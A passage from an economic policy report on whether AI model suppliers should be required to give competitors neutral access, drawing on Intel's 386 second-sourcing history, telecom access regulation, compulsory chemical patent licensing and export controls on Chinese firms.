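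Besanson proposed an audit to detect discrimination. Testers would send identical requests through the supplier's own product and through its API at the same time of day, and compare speed, errors and limits on length. They would repeat this for months to separate temporary shortages from lasting gaps. The comparison is difficult because a supplier's own product usually adds hidden instructions, search and stored results, so testers would have to match these or decide which count as unfair advantages. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over tools built on its API, but this proves little because nobody had published a systematic audit.

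### Rules that would require neutral access

American antitrust law does little to stop a supplier from cutting off a competitor. Brookings noted that, under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. Several authors have therefore proposed neutrality rules that would require model suppliers to treat similar customers alike.

Ramzanali and Rajan drafted a statute modelled on American communications law for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group on regulation. It would forbid unreasonable discrimination in price, speed, reliability and access to model versions among "similarly situated" customers, including the supplier's own products. Suppliers could not give affiliated companies priority when computing capacity is short, charge customers for switching, or use customers' private business information to compete with them. They could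 still sell better service at a higher price. Ramzanali and Rajan believed this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, supports the same approach in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). Neither Congress nor the European Commission seems ready to adopt it. Brookings judged new American legislation unlikely, and Ramzanali and Wheeler noted that the Commission had recently decided not to extend its Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

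Besanson's version would apply only when customers depend heavily on the supplier, the supplier competes with them, measurements show discrimination, and switching is expensive. It builds on three duties from a companion paper, Besanson and Celani (2026): equal service, open records of how an AI assistant chooses between competing tools, and fair terms. Besanson added a fourth duty for models that only some customers can use. The supplier would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the conditions for wider release. Besanson judged that Project Glasswing met these requirements in April 2026. The original hidden limits on Fable 5 probably would not have, since Anthropic had not said how they could be lifted.

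Neutrality would reduce customers' fear of losing access when their supplier becomes a competitor, which is one reason for them to build their own models. It would not protect them from a government order like the June directive, since the Vanderbilt draft exempts suppliers complying with the law. Its effect on large customers depends on whether it allows discounts. Requiring the same price for every customer could push a large buyer into building its own model, as in Katz's example. Besanson allows volume discounts, and the Vanderbilt draft could allow them if a large buyer and a small one are not "similarly situated".

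Suppliers can also respond to a rule by changing their prices. Xu and colleagues found that requiring full openness could lead a developer to give up on keeping its customer and charge the high fee instead, which they called an openness trap if welfare fell. In their illustration, the trap appears only when the parameter k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, close to the limit of the range they studied, and it can disappear if customers can apply what they have learned to another model. The trap is therefore a reason to watch fees after introducing a rule, but only a weak reason to reject one. The history of mandatory access to telephone networks is better evidence of how suppliers respond.

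Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, opposed early intervention. He argued that most arrangements between technology platforms and AI developers are an efficient division of labour, in which platforms provide capital and computing and developers specialise in models and applications. This argument defends partnerships and investments well, but it is less convincing when a supplier starts competing with a customer and then cuts it off.

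### Whether forced access would help less careful developers

Safety is suppliers' best argument against neutrality rules. A supplier that must serve every competitor may help one with weak safeguards build a dangerous model sooner. AI help can determine whether a developer catches up with the leaders or falls further behind, so forced access could create more frontier developers than the fear of a cut-off does. The Vanderbilt draft makes exceptions for foreign adversaries, companies under sanctions or export controls, illegal activity and security incidents, but not for an American competitor with poor safeguards.

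Supporters of neutrality can answer that the supplier should not judge its competitors' safety, because it has a commercial interest in finding them unsafe. Its limits may also affect people who are not building frontier models. Goldman reported that Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained on X that the Fable 5 limits would hinder researchers developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

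The two sides disagree less about customers that only build applications. Such a customer rarely needs help with pretraining or chip design, so a law could guarantee its access and still let suppliers refuse help with frontier training. An independent body, rather than the supplier, could decide whether a competitor's safeguards are good enough to lift the refusal. The regulator would have most trouble with companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool and also trains models for it. Cursor could use help with training to build a small in-house model or a future frontier one, and much of the code would look the same.

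## Second sources in the chip industry

A second source is an independent supplier that can deliver the same input or an interchangeable one. Until the mid-1980s, chipmakers routinely created second sources by licensing competitors to make and sell their chips, because large buyers disliked depending on one company. The practice faded after Intel refused to license its 386 processor. How Intel's customers responded is a useful test of whether limiting access drives customers to build rival products.

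### Why buyers wanted two suppliers

Second sourcing began with the American military, which bought almost all integrated circuits in the mid-1960s. Four former Intel executives described how it spread in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008). The government could use any American patent without a licence, so several firms could bid to make the same part. Early chips were unreliable, buyers could not forecast how many they would need, and factories could not forecast how many they would produce. A second supplier eased shortages. As computer makers bought more chips in the 1970s, they copied the military's rules, and their purchasing departments often rejected designs that included a part only one company could supply. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), they wanted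 competition and a reliable supply.

Some second sources announced chips that they never shipped. Jack Carsten, who ran Intel's components business, recalled that a chipmaker wanted competitors to announce that they would make its part and then fail to ship any. But about a dozen companies did make Intel's 8085 processor, and Intel gave some of them its masks, the templates for printing the circuits, so that customers would get exactly the same chip.

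### IBM and the agreement of 1982

Intel introduced its 8086 processor in 1978 and soon lost its only American second source, Mostek, which switched to Motorola's competing 68000. Siemens and Fujitsu had also agreed to make the 8086 but could not, even with Intel's help. IBM chose the 8088, a variant of the 8086, for its first personal computer, launched in August 1981.

Intel's executives disagreed about when IBM demanded a second source. Carsten remembered IBM's purchasing department threatening to use the Motorola chip unless Intel found an American partner that could deliver. Dave House, who later ran Intel's microprocessor business, remembered the pressure coming after the PC's launch, because the PC team had worked outside IBM's purchasing rules. The dates fit House's account better, since Intel signed with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) in February 1982. If House is right, IBM won the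 concession when it already depended on Intel's chip, probably because it was buying so many.

AMD was working with another chipmaker, Zilog, and wanted a long commitment before it switched to Intel. Its agreement with Intel ran for ten years, though either company could leave after five with a year's notice. AMD paid cash for the right to make the 8086. From 1985 it was to earn the right to make later chips by designing products that Intel would accept, and a formula based on size and complexity set how many points each product was worth. By 1984 AMD had designed nothing Intel wanted, so Intel lent it enough points to get the 186 and 286 processors in return for higher royalties.

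IBM also became its own second source. In 1983 Intel allowed it to make Intel processors for use in IBM computers, provided that it bought an agreed share of its needs from Intel.

### Why a supplier might invite a competitor

Intel expected the licence to enlarge the market for its chips by more than the sales it would lose to AMD. Two economic models explain how that can happen. In *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, Shepard (1987) considered buyers whose contracts can specify price but not quality. Competition between two suppliers makes a promise of high quality credible, which it would not be from a single supplier. The resulting increase in demand may make licensing profitable even if it raises the industry's costs.

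Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied customers who must pay a setup cost before they can use a product. Once they have paid it, a monopolist can raise the price. Customers who foresee this may never buy the product, so a monopolist can gain by committing itself to later competition.

A simple example shows why the size of the setup cost matters. Suppose a chip is worth $100 to a computer maker in each of two periods and costs $20 to make. Before the first period, the computer maker must pay a setup cost for design and software, expressed here per chip bought in each period. It invests before it knows the second-period price, but it can work out that a sole supplier will charge $100 and that competition from a second source will bring the price down to $20. It invests only if it expects at least to break even over both periods.

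| Setup cost | Who can supply later | Second-period price | Highest first-period price | Supplier's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | The supplier alone | $100 | $40 | $100 |
| $60 | Supplier and second source | $20 | $120 | $100 |
| $130 | The supplier alone | $100 | −$30, so no sale | $0 |
| $130 | Supplier and second source | $20 | $50 | $30 |

If the setup cost is $60, the supplier can offset its high later price with a low introductory price, so a second source adds nothing to its profit. At a setup cost of $130, the supplier would have to pay customers $30 per chip. If it cannot do that, for example because some customers would take the money and never build a computer, it sells nothing without a second source. This matches Farrell and Gallini's result that commitment helps when setup costs are large.

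The supplier can also collect a royalty on the second source's sales, but the royalty raises the second-period price. A royalty above $50 per chip would bring back the original problem.

Unreliable supply also lowers the supplier's profit in this example. If the customer sees a 20% chance of getting no chips from anyone in the second period, its expected gain in that period falls from $80 to $64. The most it will pay in the first period then falls from $50 to $34, and the supplier's profit falls from $30 to $14. If the chance is above 37.5%, the supplier cannot sell at a profit. A second source removes this risk only if the original supplier cannot stop it from delivering.

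### Intel keeps the 386

From mid-1984 Intel planned to be the only maker of the 386, which it introduced in October 1985. An arbitrator, the retired judge Barton Phelps, later found that Intel had decided to accept no more products from AMD and to hide that decision. *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages* (Slater 1992) quotes internal Intel notes, one of which warned that "a public sole source strategy would limit the 386 market". Intel let customers go on believing that AMD would be a second source, so it kept the benefit of that promise without having to compete with AMD.

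Carsten wanted to give AMD the 386 design. House argued that it made no sense to spend heavily on beating competitors and then hand them the winning design, and Intel's president, Andy Grove, sided with House. Intel also needed a partner less than it had in 1982. Its manufacturing had become more reliable, and it planned to make the 386 in two of its own factories so that a fire or an earthquake at one would not stop supply. Courts had also begun to treat microcode, the small program inside a processor, as protected by copyright, which made copying riskier.

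George Alexy, a former Intel marketing manager, said in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) that many customers had also already written software for Intel's architecture and could not easily afford to rewrite it. The 386 ran that software unchanged, so adopting it added little setup cost. By Farrell and Gallini's reasoning, Intel could therefore be the chip's only supplier without losing many buyers.

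Compaq, a maker of IBM-compatible computers, was the first to sell a 386 machine. It launched the Deskpro 386 in September 1986, after IBM had turned the chip down, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Intel i386 turns 40 years old*. Other computer makers followed. A 1988 news report, *Intel Introduces A Faster Chip For PC Software*, put the chip's price at roughly $300. By 1989 the 386 brought in about half of Intel's revenue.

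IBM did try to build its own processor, but not because Intel refused to license AMD. It was already developing a faster version of the 286 under its licence, to regain control of the PC from Compaq and other firms that had copied it. IBM and Intel agreed to end both IBM's right to make Intel's processors and its obligation to buy them. IBM's own chip failed, according to Carsten. IBM went on buying from Intel but sold its 20% stake in the company.

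### AMD builds its own 386

AMD asked a court to order arbitration in April 1987. The case took four and a half years and included 355 days of hearings. The arbitrator, Phelps, ruled that AMD had not earned rights to the 386 under the contract, but that Intel had acted in bad faith by keeping AMD waiting. In February 1992 he awarded AMD $15 million for Intel's failures over two other chips. AMD had asked for $2.2 billion. Intel kept $23 million of disputed royalties, so it came out $8 million ahead in cash.

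A permanent, royalty-free licence mattered more to AMD. It covered any Intel technology in AMD's own version of the 386, which AMD had been selling since March 1991. A state appeals court revoked the licence in 1993 (Los Angeles Times, *Court Revokes AMD Rights to 386 Technology*, 1993), and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 1994.

AMD had worked out the design by taking apart Intel's 386 and studying it. Phelps thought AMD should have started in July 1986, when the 386 became available, and he blamed its losses largely on its own inertia. He wrote that he would have awarded AMD at least $268 million if not for that delay. AMD had been Intel's licensed partner for years and already made processors, yet its chip arrived more than four and a half years after Intel's.

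Slater (1993), in *Multivendor 386/486 Market Burgeoning*, estimated that AMD had taken most of the 386 market within two years. The table shows list prices for orders of 1,000 chips. The 486 was the next generation, and its full version, the 486DX, had no direct competitor.

| Chip | Price in early 1992 | Price in early 1993 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 386DX, 40 MHz | $180 | $78 | 57% |
| Intel 386DX, 33 MHz | $190 | $97 | 49% |
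| Intel 486DX, 33 MHz | $417 | $317 | 24% |
| Intel 486DX, 50 MHz | $610 | $469 | 23% |

When it had no direct competition, Intel usually cut prices by about 5% a quarter, or roughly 19% a year. The price of the 486DX fell slightly faster than that, and the price of the 386 fell more than twice as fast. Some of the difference comes from the 386's age, but AMD's arrival probably explains much of it.

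The biggest customers were the slowest to use the new source. IBM, Dell and Compaq still bought almost entirely from Intel, although IBM put AMD chips in a cheap model for Europe. Intel moved its buyers on to the 486 and had record earnings. A second source one generation behind gave customers cheaper old chips, but they still depended on Intel for the newest ones.

In early 1991 Intel was the only company selling 386 and 486 processors. Two years later AMD, Cyrix and Texas Instruments also sold compatible chips, and IBM offered its own to other computer makers on circuit boards. Chips and Technologies had entered the market and left it. Nearly all of these new suppliers were chip companies attracted by a large and profitable market. IBM was the only big computer maker among them, and it had made most of its own chips for decades.

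### A second source needs enough customers

A second source can weaken if too few customers buy from it. *Incapacitating the Competition* (Grigolon and Sovinsky, 2026) covers 2002 to 2009, when Intel had about 80% of the PC processor market and AMD had most of the rest. Until 2007, Intel gave some PC makers rebates and other payments on the condition that they bought few or no AMD chips.

Grigolon and Sovinsky measured these restraints from litigation records and compared them with sales. Each additional severe restraint on one PC maker reduced AMD's share at the others by 0.3 percentage points at first and by 2.6 points, about a quarter of AMD's average share, in the long run. Intel chose whom to restrain and might have picked firms that were about to change their orders, so Grigolon and Sovinsky used the intensity of antitrust action against Intel to help isolate the restraints' effect.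 The long-run estimates depend more on their model than the short-run ones do.

In their model, the share of its chips that a buyer takes from AMD is

w = (a + κS) / 2φ.

Here a is AMD's advantage in price and performance, less the ordinary trouble of switching. S is AMD's viability, meaning its capacity, finances and reputation, κ measures how much viability makes switching easier, and φ is the cost of adjusting. Viability grows with sales:

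next period's S = this period's S + η × AMD's share of this period's sales,

where η measures how strongly sales build viability. Take a = 0, κ = φ = 1, η = 0.5 and an initial S of 0.4. Every buyer takes 20% of its chips from AMD, S rises to 0.5 and the share rises to 25%. If Intel signs exclusive deals with half the buyers in the first period, S reaches only 0.45 and the others take 22.5%. They buy a tenth less from AMD although they signed nothing.

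No single buyer has much reason to prevent this, since its orders hardly affect AMD's future. Customers of AI models face the same problem. A customer that cites an open-weight model to get a discount from its supplier, and then stays with the supplier, gives the open model's developer no revenue. If most customers do this, the developer may stop publishing new models, and customers would then lose that bargaining power. The problem matters much less when a customer plays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against each other, because all three are large.

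### PowerPC

IBM backed an alternative to Intel's architecture while it continued to buy Intel's chips. On 2 October 1991 it signed an alliance with Apple and Motorola to develop PowerPC, a family of processors based on an IBM design. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Alliance* (1991), IBM meant to use the chips in its Unix systems and keep Intel processors in its mainstream PCs. Apple's Macintosh computers already used Motorola chips, so Apple was moving to a new generation of processor rather than away from Intel. Fear of losing supply played little part in the alliance, which analysts thought gave IBM and Apple a chance to take control of the industry's standards back from Intel and Microsoft.

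Apple released the first PowerPC Macintoshes in March 1994 and had sold more than 1.5 million by June 1995. But according to an editorial in Microprocessor Report that month, the chips had replaced only Motorola's older ones and had "negligible impact" on sales of Intel-compatible processors. The first PowerPC chip sold for half the price of a comparable Intel Pentium. Its successor came six months late and was about 15% faster than a Pentium at the same clock speed, instead of the planned 60%. PC users who switched would also have had to give up software written for Intel's architecture or run it slowly through emulation.

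Apple sold about 42.8 million PowerPC Macintoshes over 12 years, while PCs outsold them by about 30 to 1, according to Low End Mac's *PowerPC Architecture Was Not a Failure*. In 2005 Apple announced that it would move to Intel. Three experienced companies with an assured buyer had produced a working alternative in less than three years, but it had little effect on Intel's business. Changing AI models is much easier than changing processor architectures was, so an equally good rival model at half the price would probably win customers faster.

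### Customers that design their own chips

Apple, Google and Amazon have since gone further than most of Intel's customers did in the 1980s by designing their own processors. Apple has used its own designs in phones and tablets since 2010, and in 2020 it announced that the Macintosh would switch from Intel's chips to its own. Google has run AI models on its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) since 2015. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, then introduced a general-purpose processor, Graviton, in 2018 and a chip for training AI models, Trainium, in 2020.

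Performance seems to have been Apple's main reason for changing chips. Apple justified both its switch to Intel in 2005 and its switch away in 2020 mainly by computing performance per unit of power. Intel's new chips were arriving late before the second switch, but Intel had not threatened to stop selling to Apple. Leaving Intel gave Apple control over when its computers improved, which addressed a concern about the quality and timing of supply rather than a cut-off.

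Google and Amazon designed their own chips mainly to cut costs. Google estimated in 2013 that if its users spoke to voice search for three minutes a day, it would need twice as many data centres if it kept using ordinary processors. Amazon markets its chips to cloud customers mostly on performance for the price. Both companies still buy large numbers of processors from Nvidia, Intel and AMD. *Strategic bi-sourcing* (Beladi and Mukherjee, 2008) shows that a firm may make some of an input itself, even at a higher cost than its supplier's, because doing so lowers the price the supplier charges for the rest. Nvidia's high profit margins on AI chips make that motive plausible.

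The shortage of AI chips that began around 2023 has given both companies another reason to continue, but it cannot explain programmes that started years earlier. Public statements are imperfect evidence, because a company has reason not to say publicly that it fears its main supplier, but the timing and the continued buying suggest that price and performance were the main motives.

All three send their processor designs to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, instead of building their own factories, and so exchanged one dependence for another. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, attributed the rise of such manufacturers to the rapidly rising cost of leading-edge factories, which specialised firms can spread over many customers. Apple's and Amazon's general-purpose processors also use an instruction set licensed from the British company Arm. A customer can therefore own the part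 of a chip that matters most to its product and leave manufacturing, the most expensive stage, to others. Post-training an open-weight model divides the work in a similar way, since another company has already paid for pretraining.

Google and Amazon also rent their chips to other companies, including Anthropic, so two of the chip industry's customers became suppliers. Both had enormous internal demand and cloud businesses through which to sell. Apple also built its own chips successfully, but it keeps them for its own products and so did not add a supplier to the market.

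### How well the comparison fits AI models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, but they are second distributors rather than second sources. They resemble Intel's two factories, which protected customers against an accident at one site but not against a decision by Intel. A customer that can reach Claude through two clouds is safer if one of them fails or runs short of chips, but has no extra protection if Anthropic withdraws the model, whether by choice or on a government's orders, as happened in June 2026.

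A rival closed model is a more independent alternative, though not the same product. It resembles the chips AMD sold after it stopped copying Intel's designs. House pointed out that these chips ran the same software as Intel's but no longer fitted the same socket, so a computer maker had to design a new circuit board to use them. An AI customer that switches models usually has to retest its product and reword its prompts, which costs far less than designing a board.

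Hosted open-weight models come closest to second-sourcing in chips. Twenty-six companies sell access to Kimi K3, so a customer can change hosts and keep the same model, and its developer, Moonshot AI, cannot recall the copies. This protection applies only to models already published. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, just as AMD's rights to the 286 did not give it the 386. An open model is also not a second source for Claude or GPT-6, because it is a different and usually somewhat weaker model.

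The theory helps explain why closed developers have not licensed independent second sources. Setup costs for most AI customers are still low, so fear of higher prices later deters few of them from starting. If agents that accumulate a company's knowledge make leaving much harder, cautious buyers may demand a stronger promise, and a developer might then license another company to run its model. The licence would reassure customers only if the developer could not revoke it in a dispute. That would conflict with restrictions meant to prevent misuse, because the developer could no longer withdraw a dangerous model everywhere. The licence also would not protect customers from export controls if the licensed company were American too.

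A company that wants to compete with a frontier developer as AMD did with Intel faces different obstacles. American law let chipmakers take apart a competitor's chip and use what they learned in an original design. The nearest equivalent for AI models is distillation, which the leading suppliers forbid and which helps only a follower that already has a strong base model. But the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, while AMD's 386 came out more than four years after Intel's.

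## What happened when access was withdrawn or required in other industries

Relying on famous cases like AMD's leads to overestimating how often customers that lose access build a substitute. Those that build one leave behind products, lawsuits and memoirs, while those that redesign around the missing part, pay more elsewhere or give up leave little to write about. Better evidence comes from studies that compare all the firms a rule affected, including those that did nothing, with similar unaffected firms. Economists have studied telephone lines, chemical patents and export controls in roughly this way. Satellites and Apple's maps are single cases, more useful for judging how long a substitute takes to build and how good it is.

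### Telephone lines

When European countries opened their telephone markets in 1998, the former monopolies owned the copper wires that ran from each home to the local exchange. Few newcomers could afford to lay their own, so regulators made the former monopolies lease theirs at prices based on cost. Some authors want neutrality rules for AI suppliers that would work similarly.

Telecoms regulators hoped newcomers would lease first and build later, a path the economist Martin Cave called the ladder of investment. A newcomer first sells broadband that runs entirely on the incumbent's equipment. Once it has customers, it rents the bare wire and installs its own equipment at the exchange, and finally it lays its own lines. Bourreau, Dogan and Manant, in *A Critical Review of the "Ladder of Investment" Approach*, explain that the regulator pushes newcomers to move up the ladder by raising the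 access charge over time or by setting a date when the right to lease ends. For an AI customer, the matching rungs would be buying access through an API, post-training an open-weight model and pretraining its own.

Bacache-Beauvallet, Bourreau and Gaudin (2014), in *Dynamic Entry and Investment in New Infrastructures*, tested the ladder on 15 EU countries over 17 half-years. They found weak support for the step from the lowest rung to rented wires and none for the step from rented wires to new networks. The result held after allowing for competition from cable broadband and changes in rental prices.

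One reason companies that lease infrastructure might put off building their own is that they gain experience of the market while leasing. In Bourreau and Drouard's model (*Progressive entry and the incentives to invest in alternative infrastructures*, 2014), that experience delays building if building looks promising, but brings it forward if building looks unattractive.

Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, measured how access rules affected investment by more than 70 operators in 20 EU countries between 1997 and 2006. They scored each country from 0 to 1 by how many of five access rules it had adopted. Regulators tended to tighten the rules where incumbents had invested more, which could hide the rules' effect on investment, so Grajek and Röller used political attitudes and the rules in comparable countries to isolate the part of regulation that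 did not depend on local investment.

Let R be the change in a country's score, and let I and E be the long-run changes in the logarithms of the incumbent's and the newcomers' infrastructure. The estimates imply

0.676 × I = 0.179 × E − 0.975 × R

0.817 × E = 1.195 × R − 0.407 × I

Grajek and Röller estimate that a 0.5 increase in their index of telecoms access regulation, about the change in the older EU member states between 1997 and 2002, reduces incumbents' infrastructure by 47% and increases new entrants' by 96%. At average sizes, that is €1.1 billion less for each incumbent and €444 million more for each country's entrants combined, or a net loss of €16.4 billion across the EU.

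But a change in logarithms is close to the percentage change only when it is small. The exact conversion gives a 37% loss for incumbents and a 162% gain for newcomers. At the same average sizes, the loss and the gain nearly cancel, and the net loss shrinks to about €3 billion. The estimates for newcomers are also only weakly significant, so the study doesn't establish whether total investment rose or fell. Its finding that incumbents invest less when they have to share is better supported, though Deutsche Telekom, the German incumbent, had an interest in that result. Grajek and Röller (2011) disclosed in seminar slides that the company had initiated and supported the work.

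Where access to the incumbent's telephone network was easier, newcomers invested more as a group but less on average. More firms entered, and each relied more on the incumbent's network. If AI customers behaved the same way, restricting access would leave fewer of them in the market, with each one building more, which gives some support to the claim that restriction creates rivals. However, Grajek and Röller had no data to separate new networks from equipment that newcomers installed to use the incumbent's wires, so the higher investment per firm may not have gone into building networks. The comparison is also limited because telephone wires last for decades, while a frontier developer has to replace its model within a year or so.

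### German chemical patents

Access can also teach customers how to build rival products. Before the First World War, German firms dominated synthetic chemistry and held most US patents in the field. During the war the US government confiscated more than 4,500 enemy-owned chemical patents, and from 1919 to 1926 it licensed 727 of them to 326 American firms. The government chose the timing for reasons unrelated to the state of American chemistry, so the episode is a good test of whether access has this effect.

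Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided chemical inventions into 7,248 narrow fields, 336 of which received at least one licence, and compared American patenting in licensed and unlicensed fields from 1875 to 1939. Licensing raised American invention by about 20%. As a check, they found no effect on French inventors, who could not use the licences.

The full gain came only eight to nine years after licensing, and in the 1930s Americans were taking out nearly 60% more patents in the licensed fields. A patent license did not give manufacturers all the knowledge they needed. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia could not make a gout drug from its confiscated German patent. The German company BASF had left critical details out of its patent on making ammonia, and American firms needed almost ten years to replicate the process.

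Firms learned mainly by producing the inventions themselves. A licence held by the chemical company Du Pont affected Du Pont's later inventions about four times as much as one held by another firm. Firms chose which patents to license, and they may have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena therefore repeated the analysis using all the patents available for licensing, whether or not anyone licensed them, and got similar results.

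Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing of German patents was associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. This weakens the argument that forced sharing always discourages the original developer, although losing control of patents in one foreign market does less harm than having to serve every rival at home.

An AI customer that buys access through an API gets answers without learning how the supplier made the model. A customer that runs and modifies an open-weight model is more like Du Pont. The patent study suggests that open-weight customers are more likely to build their own models later, and that they would need years of practice to do so.

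### Chinese importers after 2007

Export controls are closer to the AI case because they take away an input that customers already use. According to *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, the share of American exports subject to such controls doubled between 2010 and 2024.

In 2006 the US Commerce Department proposed to restrict exports to China of 77 kinds of product with both civilian and military uses. After a review it dropped 18, and in June 2007 it restricted the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Chinese firms up to 2013 and compares those that had imported any of the 59 with those that had imported only the dropped products.

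| Outcome | Change in the share of firms with any | Change in the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled products from the US | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in the controlled technologies | +1.1 points | +65.1% |

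The middle column is more relevant to the number of builders than the large percentages in the last column, which people who think controls backfire often cite. Of every 100 firms, the rule stopped about 18 from importing the American products and led fewer than four to do research they would not otherwise have done. Even if all the firms that did this extra research had lost their imports, about four-fifths of the firms that lost imports responded in some other way.

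Some of the results also depend on the method used. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patents was still statistically significant, but the rise in research spending was not. A third method, which needed complete records for every firm, left most of the patent results uncertain. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%, so they were funding the research from lower revenue. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the patents led to better products.

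Chinese companies that already made the controlled products reacted more sharply. Their patent applications in those technologies rose by 361%, from about 0.02 per firm each year to 0.09. Liu and colleagues identified these suppliers from tax records that began only in 2014, so they could not distinguish firms that innovated because customers had lost access from firms that won customers because they had innovated. If the effect is real, it suggests that restrictions could also create a rival AI developer by helping a specialist grow as it serves customers the leading suppliers had turned away, even if those customers build nothing themselves.

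### Companies on the Entity List

The American government also restricts sales to named companies by putting them on the Entity List. American firms then need a licence to supply them, which the government usually refuses. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared Chinese companies on the list with Chinese companies that were not, using financial records from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%, but did not significantly change the measures that predict bankruptcy, and the typical listed company survived. Some of the lost business may have moved to related companies that were not on the list, but the data could not show this.

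Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied both American suppliers and the Chinese customers they stopped selling to because of export controls. Listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and bought more from suppliers in other countries, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. For years, Chinese chipmakers bought machines that American rules did not yet cover from the Dutch company ASML.

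The American suppliers had a harder time finding replacements. In the three years after a control took effect, they did not gain new customers at home or in allied countries, and their revenue fell by 8.6%. The 156 affected suppliers lost about $130 billion in total stock market value. They also stopped selling to other Chinese customers that the rules did not name, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. The June 2026 directive on AI models likewise cut off customers it did not name.

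CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to one of the study's co-authors, argues that controls should be judged by whether they also block supply from other countries rather than by lost sales, because otherwise foreign competitors take the market and China develops substitutes faster. This is a reasonable criticism of using the $130 billion figure to judge the policy. It also implies that if one AI supplier restricts access, customers will mostly move to another, as long as others are willing to sell.

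### Chinese chips in 2026

Andrew Ng compared the June 2026 directive to chip controls, and Huawei is the best example of the Chinese response he had in mind. Huawei designed its own phone chips and had TSMC make them until American rules stopped this in late 2020. It then bought phone chips from the American company Qualcomm that worked only on older 4G networks. In late 2023 it returned to chips of its own design, made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

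The replacement took three years and was worse. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a later Huawei chip, the Kirin 9030. SMIC had packed its transistors slightly more densely than TSMC does in its N6 process, at 113.4 million per square millimetre against 107.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware. But N6 is several generations old, and SMIC's production was more complex and costly because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. The Kirin performed about as well as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest processor core used 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core did 20% more work on one watt.

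Chinese designers have taken a large part of their home market for AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of that market at about 95% before export controls, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huang has reason to stress the damage because he wants permission to sell in China, but the later figures come from the research firm IDC.

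Chinese chipmakers' market share is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the Chinese government steered buyers toward domestic chips. Beijing had already begun encouraging companies to buy them when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Nvidia still dominated the most demanding work. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expected large improvements by 2030 but thought Huawei unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit what it most needs to grow.

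State support also began before most of the controls. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, years before Huawei lost access to TSMC. The controls gave Chinese manufacturers a captive market: SMIC earned a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Cutting off access therefore helped to create rivals, but with a government paying part of the cost and finding the customers. A company that loses access to an AI model would normally have to cover the cost and find customers itself. Governments worried about American control of AI could provide that support, and they are more plausible sponsors of a new frontier developer than most companies are.

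### Satellites without American parts

In 1998 the US Congress decided to treat commercial communications satellites as weapons for export purposes, after investigations into help that American satellite companies had given Chinese rocket engineers. From March 1999, American companies needed State Department approval to export satellites and their components. The rules also applied to American components in foreign satellites, so a European satellite with American parts could not, in practice, fly on a Chinese rocket.

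The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a version of its Spacebus satellite that it advertised as free of restricted American parts, so customers could launch it on cheap Chinese rockets. One such satellite, Chinasat 6B, was launched in July 2007, eight years after the rule took effect. The work was slow even though Alcatel was already one of the world's main satellite makers and had to replace only some of the components.

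The substitute was also less independent than advertised. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, including parts that had ended up in these satellites, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the line. An AI company that promises a model outside US control could have a similar problem if it trains on American chips or rents American data centres.

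American satellite makers lost market share in the decade after the rule, and their industry blamed it. Congress eventually agreed that the rule was too broad, and in 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to looser controls, though not for exports to China. It is hard to say how much of the loss the rule caused, because satellite orders also slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s. An opinion piece published by CEPA, a policy institute, blamed tighter controls in the 1980s for driving American toolmakers out of business, but that effect is also hard to isolate because Japanese competitors were taking their customers in the same years.

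### Apple Maps

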